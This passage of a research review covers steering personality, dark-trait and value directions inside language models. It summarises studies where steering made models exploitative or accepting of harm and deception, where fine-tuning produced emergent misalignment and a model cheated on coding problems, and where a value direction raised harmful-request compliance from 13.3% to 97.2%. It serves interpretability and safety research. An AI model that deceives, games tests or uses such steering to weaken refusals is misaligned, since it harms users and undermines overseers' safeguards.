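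The effect of steering also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted character, steering no longer changed the model's choices. In open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, they saw little effect even without the description. They judged these answers by reading them, so they could have missed a subtle change.

A neuron that looks important for conscientiousness in questions about one topic may not stand out in questions about another. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, repeated Deng and colleagues' neuron search separately for 30 topics in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. On a simplified map of the results, those for two topics within one trait could be as far apart as those for two different traits.

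Some of that distance could come from the topics themselves. The map used how often neurons were active rather than the difference between high and low answers, so neurons that respond to a topic's vocabulary could increase the distance between topics. Choosing neurons to suit each new question did slightly raise the average score on Deng and colleagues' test, from 9.43 to 9.59 out of 10. Most of the gain came from openness, while agreeableness got slightly worse.

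### Does changing one trait change the others?

If the five traits are separate inside a model, a researcher should be able to change one and leave the rest alone. For directions, the geometry gives a simple prediction. If the angle between two trait directions is θ, steering by α along one changes the reading on the other by:

α·cos θ

At a right angle the cosine is 0, so the second reading stays the same. With a cosine of 0.3 and α = 3, it rises by 0.9.

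Frising and Balcells found that their five trait directions were nearly at right angles. That only guarantees that the traits can be read separately at the layer where the directions were measured. Later layers can still mix them, so researchers also need to check the model's output. Frising and Balcells tested steering only for extraversion.

Right angles can also come from the method. Wang (2025), in *The Geometry of Persona*, trained part of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict Big Five scores and reported as the most significant discovery that the traits lie at right angles to one another. But the training included a penalty for any other arrangement:

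penalty = ‖*W*ᵀ*W* − *I*‖²

*W* holds the five trait directions, and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero only when all five directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The result shows that the training worked, but it would have been much the same even if the traits had been thoroughly entangled beforehand.

Harada and Hamada did measure side effects. Their neuron sets for different traits overlapped much less than random sets would. This too is partly a result of the method, which favours neurons that respond to one trait's items and not to the others'. When they tried to shift the model's answers towards agreeableness or neuroticism, the answers often moved to extraversion instead. This may be because the extraversion neurons overlapped more than most with those for other traits.

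Courtis and Hu left the side effects of steering to future work, but their examples suggest some exist. A text steered towards extraversion describes a blog as "a creative outlet" and "like creating my own world", which sounds more like openness. Zhang and colleagues report TRAIT scores only for the trait they were steering, but they also tested the features on a benchmark of social skills. Turning up the extraversion feature improved self-expression but made the model worse at managing details, and turning up the neuroticism feature weakened rule-following. Attention to detail and rule-following belong to conscientiousness, so these features probably affect more than one trait.

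Zhang and colleagues compare the mixed effects with findings in people, where traits also have both benefits and drawbacks. The traits correlate in people too, so it may be wrong to expect them to separate cleanly in models. But we'd also expect mixed effects from a feature that is only loosely connected to any one trait. Steering with randomly chosen features at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

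### Removing weights instead of adding directions

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims something closer to a circuit in the strict sense. The study used Myers-Briggs types instead of the Big Five, so the result is not direct evidence about the five factors, but the method would work with any labels.

They ran each type's sample answers through a model and gave every weight a score:

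score = |weight| × average size of the activation it multiplies

The researchers kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. In Llama 2 13B, the best setting removed 60% of the weights and produced the intended type 75% of the time. The masks, which mark the weights to keep, were nearly identical for opposite types, so those types share most of the same network. The masks for introversion and extraversion differed by 1.34% on average, and those for judging and perceiving by 0.76%.

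To look for causes, Ye and colleagues took Llama 3 8B, whose answers normally fit the type ENFJ, and applied a mask that made them fit INFP. They then restored the weights the mask had removed, one part of the model at a time. Restoring most attention layers made little difference. Restoring one set of neuron weights in layer 3 moved the answers back towards the original type, from 15 perceiving and 4 judging to 6 perceiving and 13 judging.

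This is stronger causal evidence than a probe can give, because the masked weights in that layer evidently affected the result. But restoring them moved all four Myers-Briggs scores. The feeling–thinking score went from 17–3 to 11–9, even though ENFJ and INFP are both feeling types. Perhaps the original model's preference for feeling was weaker, or mixing pruned and unpruned layers disturbs the answers in general. Restoring the same weights in a model pruned with unrelated text would help distinguish these explanations. The test also treats each part separately, so it doesn't show how layer 3 works with the others, which researchers would need to know to identify a circuit in the strict sense.

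### When the questionnaire also marks the exam

Suppose a researcher uses extraversion items to find some neurons, increases their activation, and the model then scores higher on extraversion items. The neurons clearly affect answers to those items. But they might respond only to words like "party" and "talk", in which case the model could score higher without becoming more outgoing in anything else it does. The higher score can't rule this out, because the researcher used the same questionnaire to choose the neurons and to measure their effect.

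Harada and Hamada used the same 60 items to choose neurons, to decide how strongly to adjust them and to test the effect. In Frising and Balcells's steering task, five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire used to derive the directions. Courtis and Hu optimised their features for similarity to sample texts and then reported that similarity as one of their results, although they also used human judges.

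Using new items solves part of the problem. Deng and colleagues based their test questions on a different source, and Zhang and colleagues reworded all the reactions and found that their features still responded. But the new material still depends on the same definition of the trait. ChatGPT wrote the character descriptions that Deng and colleagues used to find neurons, and it also rated the answers. If its descriptions and ratings both reflect a caricature of extraversion, the neurons that produce that caricature will get the highest ratings.

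The recipe also can't fail to find a direction. If we split texts into two groups at random, their averages will still differ a little. With *n* texts in each group, *d* numbers in each activation and a variance of σ² in each number, the expected squared length of the difference is:

2·*d*·σ²/*n*

With 500 texts per group and 4,096 numbers per text, each with a variance of 1, the squared length expected by chance is about 16.4. The direction would therefore be about 4 units long even if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers can rule out a chance result by shuffling the labels many times and checking that the real direction is longer and steers the model better than the shuffled ones.

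Passing that check would show that the contrast is real, but so are many others. If a researcher sorted fictional characters into good and bad neighbours, the same recipe would very likely produce a good-neighbour direction. Steering along it would probably make the model's texts more neighbourly, because a model that understands a description can usually write in line with it. Success with extraversion therefore doesn't show that the model itself divides characters up by the Big Five. Frising and Balcells found a hint that it doesn't, since the directions along which activations varied most were almost at right angles to their trait directions. But activations also vary with wording and subject matter, so the directions of greatest variation may have nothing to do with personality.

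The more convincing results come from tests that weren't scored using a definition of the trait. When Deng and colleagues turned up the conscientiousness neurons, the model explained its answers in more detail and did better on all their tests of general ability. When they turned up the neuroticism neurons, it sounded anxious and unsure of its explanations, and its scores fell more than with any other trait. The changes in social skills that Zhang and colleagues found are similar evidence, because that benchmark marks each answer right or wrong and doesn't rate how extraverted it is.

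## Does a different construct pick out a different circuit?

The usual method finds a direction for almost any contrast, so researchers who start from dark traits or values will get different directions from those who start from the Big Five. The new directions matter if they control behaviour that the Big Five directions don't. Suppose a shop uses a language model as a sales assistant, and the model hides faults in the products. The shop would want a direction for deceit if steering the model towards agreeableness only made it hide the faults more politely, but not if that steering made it honest.

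Research on dark traits and values has so far found features, neurons and directions. Identifying a circuit in the strict sense also requires showing how these parts work together, which this research has not done, even where a paper's title mentions circuits.

### Does a darker model lie more?

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) looked for dark traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model respond to 140 items from four dark-trait questionnaires, once as a manipulative character who deceives without remorse and once as a kind and honest one. They then picked three sparse autoencoder features that were much more active in the dark answers. A language model had labelled these features "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

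Turning these features up made the model more exploitative in 12 new situations, such as deciding whether to claim credit for a team's work. Its average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5. On an empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while understanding of other people's feelings fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. But the score stayed at 1.00 in the two situations that involved deception (letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer). The model's answers in a lying game didn't change either. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception use separate pathways in the model, perhaps because safety training has concentrated on honesty.

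The lying game is weak evidence for this, because it probably didn't measure lying. The model sees what two options pay and tells another player which one is better. It gave the same answers even when a prompt described it as "a deeply Machiavellian person". When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, it still recommended option B. This looks like a response bias toward option B, which would hide any change in honesty.

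The two deception items are more informative because a prompt could change them. With the Machiavellian prompt, the average over all 12 situations was 4.83, but it could have been at most (10·5 + 2·1)/12, or about 4.33, if those two items had stayed at 1. However, both items started at the bottom of the scale, where a model may give its answer such a high probability that a moderate push towards deceit doesn't change it. The items with the largest reported increases had all started at 2.

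The result also depends on what counts as deception. Berg and Lulla treat leaving someone with a convenient misunderstanding as exploitation, and its score rose from 2.00 to 3.60. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, steering made the model accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Many people would call both deceptive. The steered model apparently accepts deception in some situations and not in others, and there are too few items to tell why.

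Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned models on dark answers and found significant shifts across their measures of behaviour. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, whereas Berg and Lulla steered only three features. Training could therefore make a model more deceptive even if steering those features doesn't.

For the 12 situations, Berg and Lulla report an effect size of *d* = 10.62. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The calculation divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation:

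*d* = (2.15 − 1.38) / √((0.09² + 0.05²)/2) ≈ 10.6

The standard deviations are tiny because they come from five runs of one model on the same questions. Studies of people usually divide by the standard deviation across people, which is much larger. With a standard deviation of 0.7, for example, the same rise would give a *d* of 1.1. The rise itself, about a fifth of the scale's range, is a better guide to how much the model changed.

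Berg and Lulla also strengthened each feature on its own, and the effects differed. "Acting without consequences" made the model more willing to retaliate and to ignore bullying, while "manipulation and control" mainly affected exploitation. They describe the combined effect as larger than the sum of the separate effects, but the combined rise was 0.77 and the three separate rises add up to 0.85. These differences don't show that the three Dark Triad traits are separate in the model, because one dark character answered the items from all four questionnaires and the method could only find features of that character.

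### Choosing features by their labels

The same study also looked for features by searching their labels for words such as "Machiavellian" and "narcissistic", and found three entirely different ones. The table compares the two sets. In the "low-benefit" dilemmas the harm achieves little, and in the "high-benefit" ones it prevents a greater harm.

| Condition | Short Dark Triad (1–5) | 12 situations (1–5) | Accepts low-benefit harm | Accepts high-benefit harm |
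|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Features found from answers, turned up | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Features found from answers, turned down | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Features found by label, turned up | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

The features found by label made the model describe itself as darker but did not raise its score on the 12 situations. Berg and Lulla conclude that such features may change what a model reports about itself without changing what it does. This is a warning to anyone who picks a feature by its name, but the evidence is mixed. The model answered the 12 situations with a digit from 1 to 5, after a prompt that presented the task as a personality questionnaire, so its answers were hardly a test of behaviour.

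The dilemma results don't fit the conclusion either. The features found by label raised acceptance of harm about as much as the others did. But turning the label-found features down, which should have made the model kinder, also raised it. Perhaps any sizeable disturbance makes this model accept more harm, in which case we can learn little about either set from the dilemmas. Steering with random features would have helped to test this.

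### Starting from misbehaviour

Other researchers begin with misbehaviour and ask what has changed inside the model. Many of them study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong medical advice makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after such training:

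1. They measured the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving most answers coherent.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly, to work out what each one represents.

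The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the badly trained models behave better. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, which a psychologist would probably not include in a list of dangerous traits. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

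None of the ten features neatly matches a Dark Triad trait, but the toxic persona feature was still useful. When just 5% of the training data was bad, its activity rose substantially, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored 0% too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models and found labels more useful for choosing which features to test. For each kind of bad advice, they took the 200 features that rose most after training and the 200 that fell most. They then read the features' descriptions and chose about 30 per model, favouring ones about manipulation, jailbreaks or safety. A fifth of these candidates caused misalignment when turned up. In Gemma 3 27B, turning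 up one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

In three of the models, they also steered with 50 random features from the same lists, a control that Berg and Lulla's study lacked. At their best settings, the random features caused misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by description. How much a feature had changed during training did not predict how well it worked. So labels can help to choose among features that are already known to change with the behaviour. Berg and Lulla searched the labels without first narrowing them to such features, which may explain their weaker results.

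Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also start from traits of practical concern, such as sycophancy. Geng and colleagues describe the method as contrasting text that expresses a trait with neutral text to get a single direction, then steering along it. This is close to the Big Five method, but the traits are problems that developers want to fix. A direction that reduces sycophancy is useful whether or not sycophancy belongs to any theory of personality. However, researchers have to name the problem first, so the method would not have led them to sarcasm.

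### Value neurons and value vectors

Some neurons also respond to values. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about everyday dilemmas as someone who holds a value, and then as someone who holds the opposite value, for each of Schwartz's four broad groups of values. In Llama 3.1 8B, at most 57 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer (under 0.4%) differed in how often they were active by at least 3 percentage points between the two roles.

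When Su and colleagues turned up the neurons for a value and suppressed those for its opposite, a judge model rated the answers as expressing the value more strongly. The effect grew as they edited more neurons, from 10 to 50. Editing random neurons made no substantial difference.

Deng and colleagues found about ten times as large a share of neurons for each Big Five trait in Llama 3 8B, a very similar model, even though they required a larger difference. The two shares are not directly comparable, because Su and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its total activity over a whole prompt was positive, while Deng and colleagues counted individual tokens. Testing whether values involve fewer neurons than traits would require applying one method to both.

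The choice of examples can also change a direction when the construct stays the same. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o for texts that did or didn't express the value of security. Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts, 22, including "online", "digital" and "financial", were not among the most frequent in the negative texts. A direction based on these texts would partly detect talk about computers and money.

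To fix this, they had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters acted on the opposite value in the same scene. The number of unmatched words fell from 22 to 8. But in one of the model's last layers, the ten words most strongly associated with the improved direction still included "installing" and "/security", which look more related to software than to Schwartz's value.

### Values by default and values on request

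A model can express a value such as benevolence with or without a prompt telling it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether prompted and unprompted expression work the same way inside the model. They collected 26,334 real user queries and had Qwen 2.5-7B answer them both with an empty system prompt and with one that assigned a value. Within each condition, they compared the answers that expressed the value with those that didn't. This gave two directions for each of Schwartz's ten values, one for default expression and one for prompted expression.

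The two directions for a value overlapped. To see what each contributed, the researchers removed the part of each that lay along the other, then steered with what remained. The table shows how much steering raised scores for the intended value, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
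| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap between the two directions, the prompted direction kept most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the default direction lost most of its effect. In free answers, what was left of the two directions worked about equally well.

Much of that extra strength seems to be obedience. Han and colleagues subtracted the default direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values, and the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering models along the average of these differences made them comply with harmful requests when a system prompt encouraged compliance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of such attacks on one benchmark rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. A "benevolence" direction derived from prompted answers alone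 could therefore also weaken a model's refusals.

This problem won't affect every study that uses role-play. Berg and Lulla compared two characters, and the model was following a prompt in both cases, so the effects of following a prompt should largely cancel out. The risk is greater when researchers compare answers that follow a prompt with answers that ignore it, or replies given in a role with the model's ordinary replies.

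The part that the default and prompted directions share looks more like a value. Han and colleagues placed the ten shared directions on a map, and the values fell roughly into the groups on Schwartz's circle. They also tested steering on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores a model's decisions for power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering towards power increased both, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. This is better evidence of an effect on behaviour than a values questionnaire can give. It doesn't show that values do better than traits, because the researchers didn't try an agreeableness direction on the same benchmark.

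### Are these different cuts through one space?

Han and colleagues also found that their benevolence directions were closer to persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness than their power directions were. An agreeableness direction would presumably be close to the benevolence, altruism and forgiveness directions. If so, these constructs may be overlapping descriptions of the same differences.

Geng and colleagues give the broadest view of how such directions are arranged. They derived directions in Qwen 2.5-7B for 385 pairs of opposites, such as "cruel" and "kind", from the model's answers while playing fictional characters known for each quality. Their comparison with human ratings had shown that the model's traits relate to one another much as they do in people's impressions. The first main dimension of the 385 directions, which accounts for 37% of the variance, separates knowledgeable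 and precise characters from ignorant and vague ones. The second, which accounts for 22%, separates warm characters from cold ones. In 1968, psychologists found a similar pair of dimensions, now usually called competence and warmth, in people's judgements of trait words.

These two dimensions leave 41% of the variance unexplained, and reaching 90% takes 21 dimensions. Another way to count dimensions is the participation ratio. If λᵢ is the variance along dimension *i*, then:

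participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If five dimensions had equal variance and the rest had none, the ratio would be 5. Geng and colleagues' value is 5.16. The ratio doesn't show what the dimensions are, so a value near 5 doesn't mean they are the Big Five. And the first two are much larger than the others here. Each dimension's share of the variance also depends on the list of traits, since a list with more words for intelligence would make competence look more important.

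Their work also suggests that a search based on trait words alone could miss some of the dark traits that safety researchers care about most. When they named a trait without a character, the model often wouldn't act out the unpleasant end. On 18 of the 54 scales where one end was harmful, they got too few usable answers for that end. Adding a character to the prompt solved this problem. The study covered only one model and involved no steering, so it shows how the model represents people's traits but not which of these directions affect its behavior.

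The Big Five directions may overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that three dimensions captured 93% to 96% of the variance among the five directions in four models, and it used them to steer all five traits. But the usual analysis first subtracts the average, which leaves at most four dimensions for five directions, so three would capture 75% even if the five were equally long and at right angles. The figures still suggest more overlap than Frising and Balcells found with a different method in a different model, where the five were nearly at right angles.

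Steering experiments also show overlap. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 13 models towards and away from each Big Five trait in small steps and scored all five traits at each step. The other traits tended to move too. The average absolute correlation between the steered trait and another trait was 0.4 in Qwen3 8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. These correlations measure how consistently the traits moved together, not how far they moved. The steered trait moved most.

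In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, and so do extraversion and openness. Only 46% of the comparisons in the models fitted this pattern, and neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in the expected way in just one model. So even if the Big Five, dark traits and values all describe one space, the traits may not be arranged exactly as they are in people. Blas and colleagues also steered models towards sadism, and in one essay about *Finding Nemo* the hero's father began to enjoy the suffering of others. They checked these results only by reading them, so we can't tell from this study how far a sadism direction overlaps with low agreeableness.

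### How much of a dark trait is new?

Geometry gives a simple way to measure such overlap. Let *a* be a direction for agreeableness and *m* one for Machiavellianism, both of length 1, and suppose (the number is invented) that the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8. We can then split *m* into a part along *a* and a part at right angles to it:

*m* = −0.8·*a* + 0.6·*n*

Here *n* also has length 1. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add to 1, so 0.8² = 64% of the squared length of *m* is shared with agreeableness and 0.6² = 36% is new. If we had directions for all five traits and they were at right angles to one another, we would add the five squared cosines to get the shared part. If the cosine for conscientiousness were −0.4 and the cosines for the other three traits were 0, the shared part would be 0.64 + 0.16 = 80%, and 20% would be new.

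These percentages describe the direction, not its effect on behaviour. Suppose that a step of a certain length towards low agreeableness makes a model lie 2 percentage points more often, while an equally long step along *n* adds 10 points. If the effects simply add up, the same step along *m* adds:

0.8·2 + 0.6·10 = 7.6 points

The new part then makes up 36% of the squared length but causes 79% of the extra lying. If *n* had no effect on lying, the step along *m* would add only 1.6 points, and a researcher who wanted to control lying would do better to use low agreeableness. Incremental validity is the same issue for questionnaire scores, but here researchers can intervene on each part separately.

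Some of the 36% could also be noise. In Geng and colleagues' data, two directions for the same trait, based on different pairs of characters, typically correlated at about 0.60. If each direction combines a shared trait component with the same amount of independent noise, about 40% of its squared length is noise, which is more than the 36% in the example. Averaging five pairs, as they did where they could, would reduce the noise to about 12%.

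An experiment to find out whether the new part affects behaviour could go like this:

1. Write pairs of scenes that differ only in agreeableness, and others that differ only in Machiavellianism, following Jin and colleagues' method. Derive each direction twice, from separate sets of scenes.
2. Remove the agreeableness part from both Machiavellianism directions, and check that the two remainders point the same way.
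3. Steer the same model by equal amounts towards low agreeableness, along the remainder and along several random directions.
4. Measure behaviour that played no part in the first two steps, such as whether an agent invents a rival offer in a negotiation. Use tasks on which the unsteered model sometimes lies, so that the rate can rise or fall.

If the remainder increased lying more than the random directions did, and the model's answers stayed coherent, Machiavellianism would capture something that agreeableness doesn't. Researchers should then also remove the parts of the remainder that align with the other four traits and Honesty-Humility, because dishonesty may account for what agreeableness doesn't. They could also run the test in reverse, by removing the remainder from a model that lies after training on dark answers and checking whether it stops lying. The same steps would work for a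 value such as power.

Even then, the remainder might not belong to a separate circuit. Two directions can have different effects because they act on different parts of a model, or because they act on the same parts to different degrees. Activation patching could help distinguish these cases. If restoring the normal output of the same few attention heads cancelled the effects of both low agreeableness and the remainder, the two would share at least part of a circuit.
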